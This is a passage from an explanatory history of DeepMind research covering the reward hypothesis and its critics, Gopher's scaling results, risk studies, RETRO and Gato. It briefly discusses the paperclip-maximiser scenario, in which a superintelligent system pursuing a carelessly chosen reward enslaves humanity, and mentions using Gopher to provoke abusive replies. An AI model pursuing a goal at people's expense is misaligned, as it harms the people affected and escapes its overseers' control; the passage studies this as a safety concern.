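The 2021 hypothesis is compatible with this result for two reasons. First, Silver and colleagues defined reward as coming from the environment, which can take the whole history into account, so the reward does not have to be Markov. Second, they distinguished their hypothesis from Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", which holds that a reward can express any goal. Theirs requires only that some reward would make a squirrel intelligent, even if rewards cannot express some other goals. *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a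 set of slides from McGill University, where Precup is a professor, also lists the two hypotheses separately. The theorem is more relevant to Hadsell's question, since someone designing a robot usually has a particular task in mind.

### Whether one number can stand for several goals

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agreed that maximising reward could produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language, but they objected to a scalar reward, meaning a single number. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst and pain, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy and the risk of hurting someone. They wanted agents to receive a separate number for each goal.

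Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of goals. Vamplew and colleagues replied that certain compromises can never get the highest weighted sum. Suppose a car has three ways of driving, which score 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, or 4 for each. If the weights add up to one, the balanced style always gets 4. One of the weights must be at least a half, so one of the extreme styles always gets at least 5. The balanced style therefore never comes first under any weighting, though many passengers would choose it.

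Setting the reward at the end of the trip to the lower of the two scores solves this, because the balanced style then earns 4 and the others earn 0. The reward is still a single number, and Silver and colleagues had mentioned weighted sums only as one example of what a reward can represent.

Strict priorities are harder to express as a single reward. If no gain in speed can make up for the slightest increase in danger, then in general no single number can represent the preference, as Vamplew and colleagues pointed out. Bowling and colleagues replied that rewards with several numbers can express more only by violating at least one of the five conditions. Strict priorities violate continuity, which requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes be exactly as good as the middle one. It is not obvious that a sensible person has to accept this condition, but most people's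 real preferences probably satisfy it. Every car journey carries some risk, so a car that gave safety strict priority would never make one.

Vamplew and colleagues also appealed to biology. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, and even if part of the brain compares them on a common scale, their relative weights change, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. This argument is weaker, because a single reward can depend on the state of the body, which Silver and colleagues counted as part of the environment. A squirrel can therefore get a larger reward for a nut when it is hungry than when it is full.

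Their engineering argument is better. An agent that tracks speed, energy and safety separately can adapt almost as soon as its owner's priorities change, while one that has only seen the total may have to learn again. The first agent can also explain a bad decision by showing which goal it traded for which. Silver and colleagues could answer that a capable enough agent would learn to track goals separately by itself, but it seems simpler to build this in.

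Vamplew and colleagues also worried about safety. The pebble collector reminded them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all resources to make paperclips. It concerned them that DeepMind researchers would call for the development of AGI without acknowledging such risks. The objection is strong because it follows from Silver's own answer to Hadsell. If almost any reward can produce general intelligence, a carelessly chosen one can produce a very capable agent with a terrible goal.

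Separate numbers would not prevent this if the designers forgot an important goal, and Vamplew and colleagues admitted that their approach could not guarantee control over a superhuman system. Silver offered a fuller reply only in April 2025, when he returned to the podcast. In the excerpts in *DeepMind*, he proposed that a person would state a general aim, such as better health, and the system would translate it into a combination of measurements, such as resting heart rate. The system would change the combination whenever people showed signs of distress. He hoped this would stop it long before it covered the world in paperclips, but said making it safe would still take an enormous amount of research.

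## The language team's case: build large models and measure what size improves

In November 2020, the same month a journal received *Reward is enough*, other DeepMind researchers began training a language model larger than GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described the model, named Gopher, a year later. The researchers compared it with five smaller models to find out which abilities improve with size.

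Eighty people signed the paper, but Jack Rae, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Dyer, Laura Rimell, Oriol Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote its introduction and conclusion, so those parts are good evidence of what the leaders of the language work believed. They considered communication in language "core to intelligence", and thought that many tasks requiring intelligence could take the form of reading one text and writing another. The internet, books and computer code also provided a huge amount of training text. But they thought predicting text only approximates what people want from a system, because the model has to predict everything in a document, including the parts nobody cares about.

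Hassabis also signed, as one of nine research advisers. He may not have agreed with every sentence, but by 2021 he was supporting work much closer to the idea of language that he had dismissed in his 2010 business plan.

The six who wrote those parts called language models "an ingredient towards intelligence" but did not argue that language was enough for AGI. The paper's model card, a form that records a model's purpose and limits, lists research into how strong language models "can contribute to AGI" among the intended uses. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021), in *Language modelling at scale*, the company's announcement, saw "tremendous potential" in language models but presented them as part of "a broader portfolio of AI research". In January 2022 an episode of DeepMind's podcast, *Speaking of intelligence* (2022), discussed whether teaching a computer about language is enough to create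 AGI. The guests included Irving, Dyer and their colleague Angeliki Lazaridou, all three of whom had co-authored the Gopher paper, published a month earlier.

Irving and several co-authors also wanted capable language models for safety reasons. People need to tell a machine what they want, including in subtle cases that take discussion, and the machine needs to explain what it did. Irving had also worked on a proposal called debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges the argument. This might let people supervise a system on questions too hard for them to check alone, but it requires models that can follow human reasoning. Rae and his co-authors called the development of safe AI "a central motivation of our work".

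### Six models trained on the same text

The model card dates Gopher to December 2020. Training took 38 days on 4,096 of Google's own AI chips in a data centre in Georgia. DeepMind announced the model on 8 December 2021, about a year after finishing it. DeepMind had a model larger than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, so judging it by publication dates makes it look a year slower than it was. According to the model card, DeepMind intended Gopher for its own researchers and would not release it publicly.

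The six models had 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. All were transformers with nearly the same design as GPT-2, and each trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had. Gopher, the largest, had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3, so it took about 1.6 times as much training compute.

The team trained the models on MassiveText, a collection it built for the purpose from 2.35 billion documents, nearly all in English. Web pages made up 58 per cent of the training text, books 27 per cent, news 10 per cent, computer code 3 per cent and Wikipedia 2 per cent. Gopher was trained on only about an eighth of the collection. The team removed repetitive and low-quality pages, near-copies of other documents, and documents that closely resembled some of the tests. It also trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text with successively more of this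 cleaning, and each of the main steps improved the models' predictions.

Rae and colleagues trained all six models on the same mixture of text, so they could attribute differences between the models to size and the extra compute that comes with it. A comparison with GPT-3 cannot isolate size, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different text, with a smaller share of books.

Gopher was about 40 times the size of the next largest model in the experiment. Where the smaller models failed and Gopher succeeded, researchers could not tell from the results whether the ability had grown steadily with size or appeared at some particular size.

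### Where size helped

Rae and colleagues tested the models on 152 tasks. For 20, they measured how well a model predicted a body of text. Most of the others were multiple-choice, and they counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer. This method tests what a model has learned without requiring it to write a good paragraph.

Researchers had published earlier language models' scores on 124 of the 152 tasks, and Gopher beat the best of those scores on 100, or 81 per cent. Compared with the best smaller model in its family, Gopher improved by more than a quarter on 79 of all 152 tasks, by less on 57, and not at all on 16.

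The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score about 25.

| Test | 7.1 billion parameters | Gopher, 280 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, high school | 30.6 | 71.6 | 46.8 |
| Reading comprehension, middle school | 31.8 | 75.1 | 58.1 |
| College biology | 27.1 | 70.8 | 45.1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 30.6 | 67.2 | 47.4 |
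| Astronomy | 28.9 | 65.8 | 48.6 |
| College mathematics | 25.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Abstract algebra | 28.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |

Gopher's reading results depended on its training text and the format of the questions as well as its size. Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model from other developers, scored only 47.9 on the high-school test, barely more than GPT-3, which has a third as many parameters. Rae and colleagues concluded that combining size with good text was crucial. They also listed the answer options in the prompt, whereas OpenAI had scored each possible answer separately. With OpenAI's method, the small models did better and Gopher did worse. Some of the gap in the table therefore comes from Gopher's ability to use a list of options, which is useful but different from understanding a passage better.

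The biology, medicine, astronomy and mathematics tests are part of MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. Gopher averaged 60.0 per cent across the set, compared with 43.9 for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8 for human experts, and it beat GPT-3 in 55 subjects. In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters expected the best system to reach 57.1 per cent by June 2022 and 63.4 by June 2023. DeepMind had finished training Gopher, whose score falls between those figures, nine months before the forecast.

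One fact-checking test gave the model a claim and asked whether it was true, false or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. Without evidence to consult, larger models were better at separating true claims from false ones, and Gopher did so 78 per cent of the time. But beyond about a billion parameters, size did not help models tell false claims from those they lacked the information to judge. Rae and colleagues inferred that the larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply. They had no GPT-3 score for comparison, but on a version with two categories and evidence supplied, Gopher scored 89 on a combined measure of accuracy, against 71 for the much smaller GPT-2.

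Gopher did not lead on every test of knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it got 57.1 per cent right with 64 examples in the prompt, while GPT-3 had scored 71.2 per cent.

Common sense improved less, partly because the smaller models were already fairly good at it. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing came within about 1.5 per cent of each other on two of the tests, though the largest model was three times the size of the smallest. One of the tests, PIQA, covers everyday knowledge of the physical world, the kind Hassabis had doubted a machine could get from reading. Gopher scored 81.8 per cent, and the best system trained specially for the test scored 91.3. So Gopher had learned a good deal about objects from text, but making the model still larger did not look like a promising way to teach it the rest.

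### Why mathematics stayed weak

Gopher scored 23.7 per cent on high-school mathematics, where GPT-3 had scored 28.1 and guessing would give 25. In abstract algebra it did slightly worse than the 7.1-billion-parameter model in the same family. That test has only about 100 questions, so a difference of three points means little, and all of these models were probably guessing. Size helped somewhat in college mathematics, but much less than in biology. Several logic tests showed the same pattern. On a test about the order of events, Gopher scored 19 per cent, lower than a smaller model.

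Rae and colleagues thought it "unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs" in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. In the conclusion they suggested that the training task might be the cause, because it is easier to learn from text which facts go together than to learn mathematics. Learning that Paris goes with France can help a model predict words in thousands of documents, while a particular sum such as 4,817 + 2,396 may appear only once, and knowing how to add helps the model predict just a few digits.

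They then raised the more hopeful possibility that a model larger than Gopher could learn to reason. Once a model has learned the easier patterns, poor reasoning may become the main thing limiting its predictions, and learning to reason would improve them. This is close to Branwen's argument about the last errors in a text. The experiment could not show which possibility was right, because a model of Gopher's size would be bad at mathematics in either case.

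Gopher also had faults that had little to do with the limits of prediction. Rae and colleagues suspected that it split numbers into tokens badly. The software that prepared its training text also turned exponents into ordinary digits, so 2⁵ became 25. To save memory, they had stored the parameters at low precision, and they later discovered that many of the corrections during training were too small to register. On many kinds of text, Gopher's loss was worse than the trend from the smaller models predicted. They wrote that either the trend failed at this size or Gopher had not trained enough. DeepMind's next large model supported the second explanation. According to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), its developers concluded that Gopher should have been four times smaller and trained on four times the text.

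The finding that Gopher and the other models of 2021 were weak at mathematics was therefore reliable, but it was a poor basis for predicting what language models would ever do, and later models overcame the weakness. Those models differed from Gopher in more than size, so their success does not refute the narrower claim that scale alone was unlikely to be enough.

Rae and colleagues came close to this conclusion when they discussed TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. In several earlier families of models, including GPT-3, the larger models had done worse, apparently because they were better at repeating what people say. Gopher reversed the trend. With ten examples in the prompt, it got 43.7 per cent right, while the 7.1-billion-parameter model got 22.9 per cent, about the same as guessing. The comparison with GPT-3 is a little unfair,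 because the test's creators had picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong. But the reversal led Rae and colleagues to warn that conclusions about the limits of better models are generally hard to draw, since changes in text or training can bring new abilities.

### Gopher in conversation

When someone typed only a question, Gopher often continued in the style of a blog post instead of replying like a chatbot. Rae and colleagues got it to converse by starting the prompt with a description of a polite, helpful assistant and a sample dialogue, which Gopher then continued in the same style. In one conversation about cell biology, it stayed on the subject, named a common gut bacterium and supplied a correct Wikipedia link. It also wrongly implied that all single-celled organisms are prokaryotes; yeast and amoebae are not.

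In another conversation, Gopher answered that Naomi Osaka had won the 2021 US Open, that no country in South America speaks French, and that e^(iπ) + 1 equals 2 (it equals 0). Asked whether it was uncertain about any of these answers, it replied that it was not. Emma Raducanu won the tournament in September 2021, nine months after Gopher finished training, so a good answer would have been that it did not know. The fact-checking test had shown the same weakness, and a larger model had not helped there.

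The team also tried the more usual method of training Gopher further, on about five billion tokens of dialogue. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred this version's replies to those of the version with only the prompt half the time, which surprised the researchers. In this experiment, Rae and colleagues did not test training on people's preferences between answers, a method they discussed as promising.

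### Harms that size would not remove

DeepMind published a study of the dangers of language models on the same day, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The team had started it in autumn 2020, around when Gopher's training began, and finished in summer 2021. Eleven of the study's 23 authors, including Irving, also co-wrote the Gopher paper.

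They described 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination and leaks of private information to fraud and the loss of creative work. They left out the benefits of language models and risks that depended on abilities several years away. They marked each risk as observed or anticipated. For example, a Korean chatbot had already leaked an address, but the leak of a military secret was only anticipated.

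Weidinger and colleagues concluded that making language models larger would not fully stop them from producing false statements. They argued that a language model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may be false. The training text contains jokes, novels and lies, but removing them would not solve the problem. A model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Other sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true at one time and false at another. Weidinger and colleagues added that language models lack grounding, which Hassabis had also worried about.

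The example of the president is weak because a prompt can include the date. Leila's cat is a better example because, however well a model predicts text, it cannot learn a fact that the text does not contain or imply. But this shows only that a model will always make some mistakes. It can still make far fewer as it grows, and Gopher's result on TruthfulQA suggests that size could help a good deal. Weidinger and colleagues finished writing before DeepMind published that result, and they cited the earlier finding that larger versions of GPT-3 did worse.

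DeepMind's researchers also pointed out that fewer mistakes could make a model more dangerous. People would check the answers of a system that was right half the time, but might come to rely on one that was right 99 per cent of the time and follow its bad medical advice. If this is correct, developers have to study how people use a model, as well as how accurate it is, to judge whether it is safe.

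The tests of Gopher support the view that size and safety are different things. Larger models responded to abusive prompts with more abuse than smaller ones did, though the effect levelled off at about seven billion parameters. Larger models were also better at recognising abuse, so developers could use them to filter it. Prompting the models with a description of a polite assistant kept abusive replies from increasing with size. But in separate research, DeepMind used Gopher to write questions that provoked the polite version into insulting the user and reciting discriminatory jokes. The stereotypes the models attached to occupations or countries did not change consistently with size.

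Rae and colleagues wanted to deal with many of these harms after the main training run. A run on this scale is too expensive to repeat for every mistake, and different uses need different behaviour: a chatbot should not be abusive, but a translation program may need to translate abuse accurately. Removing abusive text from the training data can also remove the writing of minority groups and make the model worse at detecting abuse. They accepted the risk that later correction would fail and the faults would remain until someone trained a new model. The plan was reasonable while DeepMind kept the model to itself, because its researchers could look for corrections before anyone outside depended on those corrections.

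### Looking text up instead of memorising it

The third paper published that day, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), proposed a way to get some of the benefits of size with a smaller model. The researchers reasoned that a larger model does better because it performs more computation on each token and memorises more of its training text. With their system, RETRO, they tried to supply the memory separately by giving a fairly small transformer a database to retrieve text from.

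RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. Suppose it has just written the first chunk of an article about a tennis player. Google's language model BERT converts that chunk into a list of numbers, and the system searches the database for chunks with similar lists, which tend to be about similar things. For each match, RETRO receives the matching chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. It can then draw on these passages, perhaps from other articles about the player, when it writes the next chunk. The query, key and value calculation of an ordinary transformer is also used here, except that the keys and values come from the retrieved passages. For a token in chunk number u, the model therefore estimates

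P(next token | all earlier tokens, passages retrieved for chunks 1 to u − 1).

Searching two trillion tokens takes about ten milliseconds. That is fast enough for generating text but too slow for training, so Borgeaud and colleagues found the matches for the training text in advance.

RETRO had about seven billion parameters, 25 times fewer than GPT-3, but predicted text about as well on the Pile, a varied collection of web pages, books, articles and code. Rae and colleagues reported that RETRO also took less than a tenth of the compute to train. Retrieval improved predictions roughly as much as a tenfold increase in parameters would have, and the improvement stayed about the same for models from 150 million to seven billion parameters.

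RETRO's database might have contained the text on which the researchers tested the model, so Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that were very similar to the test documents. They then measured how the results changed with the remaining overlap. RETRO gained partly by copying passages, but it also gained when there was little to copy. In actual use copying often helps, since a system that finds the right passage about a tennis final has found the answer. Developers can also see which passages RETRO used and can enlarge the database without retraining the model, neither of which was possible with Gopher when it answered the question about the US Open.

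RETRO's results fit well with Gopher's, which had suggested that much of the benefit of size is knowledge. If so, hundreds of billions of parameters are an inefficient way to store it. RETRO is much weaker evidence about reasoning, because predicting the Pile depends at least as much on knowing names and phrases as on working things out.

Borgeaud and colleagues described retrieval as "a complementary path" to scaling, and their results support that description. Larger versions of RETRO still did better than smaller ones, and the system also depended on the scale of its database, which was several times larger than the text on which GPT-3 had trained. When Rae and colleagues tried to shrink a large model by removing parameters during training, they could remove only 20 to 30 per cent before the predictions became noticeably worse. They still expected large transformers like Gopher to be a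 "transitory stage" on the way to more efficient designs.

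## Nando de Freitas, Gato and the claim that only scale remained

Gopher worked only with text. In May 2022 *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) described Gato, a DeepMind system that could also play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It was a single transformer that used the same parameters for every task. Within days Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of the paper's three senior authors, wrote on Twitter that "the Game is Over" and that AGI was now "all about scale".

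Oriol Vinyals, who had helped write the case for Gopher, and Raia Hadsell were among Gato's co-authors. Three months earlier, Hadsell had asked on DeepMind's podcast where an all-purpose reward would come from. Gato didn't need one because it learned by copying recordings. Reed and colleagues hypothesised that researchers could build a generally capable agent by scaling up data, compute and parameters while continually adding new kinds of task.

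### Turning everything into tokens

A transformer works on a sequence, so Reed and colleagues had to convert every kind of data into one.

| Data | Conversion |
|---|---|
| Text | Words and parts of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999 |
| Button presses in a game | Whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint positions and movements of a robot | Values between −1 and 1, sorted into 1,024 equal bins that carry the numbers 32,000 to 33,023 |
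| Images | Squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order |

A robot command of 0.5, for example, is three quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls into bin 768, counting from zero, and becomes token 32,768. Some sensor readings fall outside −1 to 1, so a formula first squeezes them into that range. A small network turns each image square directly into the kind of internal representation that the transformer uses for its other tokens, without first assigning it a number from a fixed list.

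For games and robots, each time step starts with the observation, followed by a separator and then the action. The steps follow one another in order of time. Gato had 1.18 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token in such sequences, much as Gopher did with text, by minimising

loss = −Σ mₗ log P(token l | all earlier tokens),

where mₗ is 1 if token l is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 if it belongs to an image or another observation. Gato therefore learned what to write and what to do, but its training did not include predicting what it would see next.

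### One step of a game and one of a robot

Suppose Gato is playing Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Gato first receives a prompt, a recording of an expert playing the same game, which helps it identify which task it faces. Then the game supplies a picture. A picture of 64 by 80 pixels is divided into 20 squares. The software adds the squares and a separator to the sequence, and the transformer assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, perhaps the token for "right", and sends it to the game. The paddle moves, the game supplies a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

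Each step in this example takes 22 tokens. Gato could attend to 1,024 tokens at a time, which is about 46 steps or a few seconds of play. Reed and colleagues found that Gato did better when it carried over some of the network's internal results from earlier steps, though they had not trained it that way.

A robot's action consists of several numbers, one for each direction in which the arm can move and one for the gripper. In simulation, Gato generated them one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, while the simulation was paused. A real arm needs a new command 20 times a second, so Reed and colleagues gave Gato only the current time step as input and had it produce all the numbers at once. It still took about a hundredth of a second too long.

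DeepMind's researchers kept Gato small so that it could run fast enough to control a robot arm. GPT-3 had about 150 times as many parameters, and its training took about 85 times as much compute. A much larger Gato would have needed faster chips or a more efficient network to control the same arm.

### Learning from recordings

About 85 per cent of Gato's training sequences came from games, simulations and robots. The rest were text and images, including some of the text collected for Gopher. Most of the game, simulation and robot sequences were recordings of other programs, many of them trained by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues got better results when they kept only episodes that earned at least 80 per cent of the reward the expert could achieve.

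Gato therefore fits a little awkwardly between the two other approaches at DeepMind. It learned from recordings of agents that had found good moves by seeking reward, but it did not seek reward itself, as the agents in "Reward is enough" would. Reed and colleagues also used reward to choose which recordings Gato would copy. They said they trained it by imitation for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why it could not learn from reward as well.

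David Silver and his co-authors had warned that systems trained by imitation may be limited to what others already do. One experiment in the Gato paper fits this warning well. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design on recordings of Atari games alone, and it beat the average human score in 44 of 51 games. The programs that made the recordings had also beaten that score in the same 44 games and fallen below it in the other seven.

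Imitation has another weakness: recordings of experts contain few mistakes, so they offer little practice at recovering from them. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later agent that handles robot arms, video games and computer screens. Its developers took a model already trained on text and images and trained it further on recordings of successful behaviour. They found that the agent was capable but rarely coped with mistakes, so they added reinforcement learning.

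Gato also lacked the main advantage of text-only models, a huge supply of free data. The internet held far more writing than records of joint movements and button presses. Reed and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested using records of human drivers and of online games. They also hoped that future agents could learn from YouTube videos, which show what people do but not the commands a robot would need to do the same. They pointed out that researchers with a simulator and a good agent for it can record as much high-quality data as they like. That works for mazes and Atari, but somebody first has to build the simulator and train the agent.

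### How well Gato did

Of the 604 tasks DeepMind counted, 596 were control tasks, which required Gato to act in a game, a simulation or the real world. The other eight were collections of text and images. Reed and colleagues scored control tasks on a scale where 0 is the result of random actions and 100 is the expert's result. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 control tasks, or about three quarters of them.

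Gato's 604 tasks were less varied than the number suggests, because 254 of them took place in DeepMind Lab, a single simulator of three-dimensional rooms and mazes. But nobody had trained one network on a similarly varied set of tasks. Almost three years later, *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the system trained on the most diverse set of such tasks.

Gato scored more than half as high as an expert on 44 of 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, though half of an expert's score can be good or poor depending on the task. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network trained only on Atari did so in nearly twice as many. Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato might close this gap. On the real robot, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 49 per cent for an earlier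 system built only for stacking. It was a bad chatbot, and gave Marseille as the capital of France.

### Three sizes and four new tasks

The experiment most relevant to de Freitas's claim compared three versions of Gato, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training, each larger version did better on average across types of control task. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* considered de Freitas's hope understandable given this result, because language models with hundreds of billions of parameters had already shown what further scaling could achieve.

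The result is encouraging, but three models are not much to extrapolate from, and the largest was only 15 times the size of the smallest. The comparison also used tasks Gato had trained on. An AGI must handle tasks its builders did not prepare it for, and Gato's results on such tasks were more mixed.

Reed and colleagues had hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, as GPT-3 learned from examples. But a useful demonstration had too many tokens to fit in the prompt, so they instead trained the network a little further on recordings of each new task, which changed its parameters. To find out what earlier training contributed, they compared four versions of the 364-million-parameter model: one trained on all the data, one on data from the same kind of environment as the new task, one on text and images only, and one with no earlier training.

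| New task | Result |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Training on all the data helped most. Text and images alone did not help. |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Training on all the data helped most, by a small margin. Text and images alone made the result worse. |
| Collecting apples in DeepMind Lab | Data from DeepMind Lab was enough. Text and images alone also helped. |
| Boxing, an Atari game | No earlier training helped. The network that started from nothing did best. |

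The first two tasks involved no pictures, which may explain why captions and web pages did not help with them. Reed and colleagues suspected that Boxing looked too different from everything in Gato's training, although that training had included dozens of other Atari games. A child who had played those games would probably learn Boxing faster than one who had never played a video game.

The best evidence that Gato could apply a learned skill to a new task came from tests on a real robot. Gato had already learned to stack a red block on a blue one. The researchers then gave it 500 demonstrations, less than three hours of recordings, of stacking a blue block on a green one, with shapes it had not seen before. After training on these and some simulated examples, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time. A network trained only on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. In a simulated version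 of block stacking, larger versions of Gato generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, which supports the argument for scale.

Gato had thus learned something it could reuse on closely related tasks, but its knowledge of language did little to improve its movements. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on agents that act in physical or simulated worlds, concluded that October that Gato did not yet fully benefit from using one network for everything. This disappointed anyone who hoped that training a network on both words and actions would supply the grounding Hassabis had thought language models lacked. But Gato was small and was trained on relatively little text, so the experiment could not show whether a larger model would have done better.

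### What de Freitas thought remained

On 13 May 2022 the technology writer Tristan Greene responded to Gato in The Next Web with *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI* (2022), whose full title added that the system made Greene fear humans would never achieve AGI. Greene compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games. The comparison captures Gato's wide range and its weakness at new tasks, but it fits less well when tasks are similar, because a console can't use a game about red blocks to play one about blue blocks.

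De Freitas answered the next day in a short thread, which The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reproduced in full. He began, "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" and then listed what remained to be done. The models had to become bigger, safer, more compute-efficient and faster at producing output. They also needed smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as sound) and "INNOVATIVE DATA". The last item, "on/offline", probably refers to learning from both an agent's new experience and stored recordings.

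"Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI", he continued. He wanted research on problems such as memory, and mentioned S4, a network design for very long sequences. He saw no need for philosophy about symbols, because he thought large networks could create and manipulate symbols themselves. He ended by agreeing with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and with Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" holds that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. De Freitas found the lesson sweet, and said he had learned it from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, a decade earlier. Sutton had also co-written "Reward is enough", so researchers could accept the lesson and still disagree about which method to scale.

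De Freitas's list of remaining work weakens his claim that only scale remained. If scaling means using more parameters, data and compute with largely the same method, only "bigger" and some of the new data clearly qualify. Smarter memory requires a different network design. Learning from fresh experience changes how the system trains, and would bring back the question of what to reward. Safety is a separate problem, as the tests of Gopher had shown.

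De Freitas seems to have taken the list from Gato's limitations. The robot could not have used a much bigger network without faster output, demonstrations did not fit into Gato's memory, and there was no large supply of recorded actions. Read this way, the list is a sensible research plan from someone who knew the system well. De Freitas was also claiming that researchers already had the basic method and could get to AGI by improving it, without a new theory of reasoning. "The game is over" exaggerates this, because a better memory design may take years to invent.

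It is also unclear what would disprove de Freitas's claim. If a new kind of memory turned out to be essential, he could say that a scaling challenge had been solved, while a critic could say that this was the missing idea. The claim would clearly have failed only if progress had required something he ruled out, such as hand-written symbolic rules.

News reports turned his opinion about how to reach AGI into a forecast of when it would arrive. Cuthbertson's (2022) article in the Independent, *‘The Game is Over’*, reported that human-level AI was "close to finally being achieved". But the article also quotes an exchange in which the machine learning researcher Alex Dimakis asked de Freitas how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine from a person. De Freitas replied, "Far still". He gave no date for AGI in the thread, unlike Shane Legg, who had long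 expected it around 2028.

He told other researchers on Twitter that safety was "probably the biggest challenge we face", and that a lack of diversity also worried him. If he meant this literally, making models larger was unlikely to solve the biggest remaining problem.

### Objections from outside

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, published the most detailed reply, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called the view "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but admitted that the name was not entirely fair, because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. Marcus objected that de Freitas looked for what else was needed almost entirely in engineering and ignored psychology, linguistics and philosophy.

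Marcus's main evidence was that AI systems made a kind of mistake people rarely make. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 got the arrangement wrong when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, while an older OpenAI system did better. Flamingo and Gato also gave some impressive answers and some baffling ones. Marcus thought such errors had persisted since critics described them in 1988, and that a strategy that solved some problems would not necessarily solve the rest.

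The cubes were a good reply to the remark that large networks had no trouble with symbols, but they are weaker evidence about scale. One bad picture shows that a system is unreliable. To learn whether size helps, a researcher has to count such errors in small and large models built the same way. Marcus was right that extrapolating from past success is risky, but assuming that an error will persist because it has persisted so far is equally risky. The Gopher team had already seen a larger model reverse a trend on questions about common misconceptions.

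Marcus also pointed out that nearly all the world's software still relied on knowledge that people had written into it. He cited Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature that works out a pattern from one example without large amounts of data. This does not show that neural networks need such knowledge inside them, because a network can also learn to write and run ordinary programs.

Marcus wrote in *What game over for the latest paradigm* that de Freitas never replied to these criticisms. Marcus conceded in the same post that the belief in scale remained popular largely because bigger models had kept doing more impressive things.

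Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a position closer to de Freitas's. In a 17 May post quoted in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022), he wrote that scaling up was "necessary but not sufficient" because "we are still missing some fundamental concepts". He thought some of these concepts might be found soon, but nobody knew how many there were, so nobody could predict how long human-level AI would take. He avoided the term AGI because he considered even humans specialised.

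According to The Decoder, LeCun wanted machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, and to predict how their own actions would change it. He also wanted them to plan by breaking a large task into smaller ones, and to cope with a world that is only partly predictable. He wanted all of this to work with gradient-based learning, the method neural networks already use to adjust their parameters, so he was not asking for a return to hand-written rules.

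Gato illustrates LeCun's point. It was not trained to predict observations, so it could learn that an expert moves the paddle to the right without learning where the ball goes next. It may have picked up some of this anyway, because knowing where the ball is going helps to predict the expert's move. But unlike AlphaGo, which searched ahead, it had no procedure for comparing the likely results of several actions. De Freitas's list does not mention planning. That July, Hassabis called scale necessary but perhaps not sufficient, a view closer to LeCun's than to that of de Freitas, his research director.

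MIT Technology Review collected further objections in *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model*, published on 23 May. Jacob Andreas, who studies language processing at MIT, said that researchers were "still quite far" from a system that could meaningfully adapt to tasks unlike those in its training. He also said that making models larger would not give them lifelong learning, in which a system that has been taught something understands the implications and uses them in all its other decisions. Gato's results on new tasks support the first objection. As for the second, Gato could not learn from even one useful demonstration without further training.

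Andreas did think text could help robots. A robot trained on text about making tea would start with the steps, and a rough guess at which cabinet to look in, the first time it entered a kitchen. Reed and colleagues hoped to get this benefit from a shared network, but Gato mostly failed to show it.

Two other critics in the article were more concerned about the effects of the excitement. Emmanuel Kahembwe, an AI and robotics researcher, said it left other interesting topics without money or attention. Vilas Dhar, the president of a foundation that funds AI projects, thought talk of AGI distracted people from problems they could use AI to address now. These are reasonable complaints about priorities, but they don't affect whether de Freitas was right about the method.

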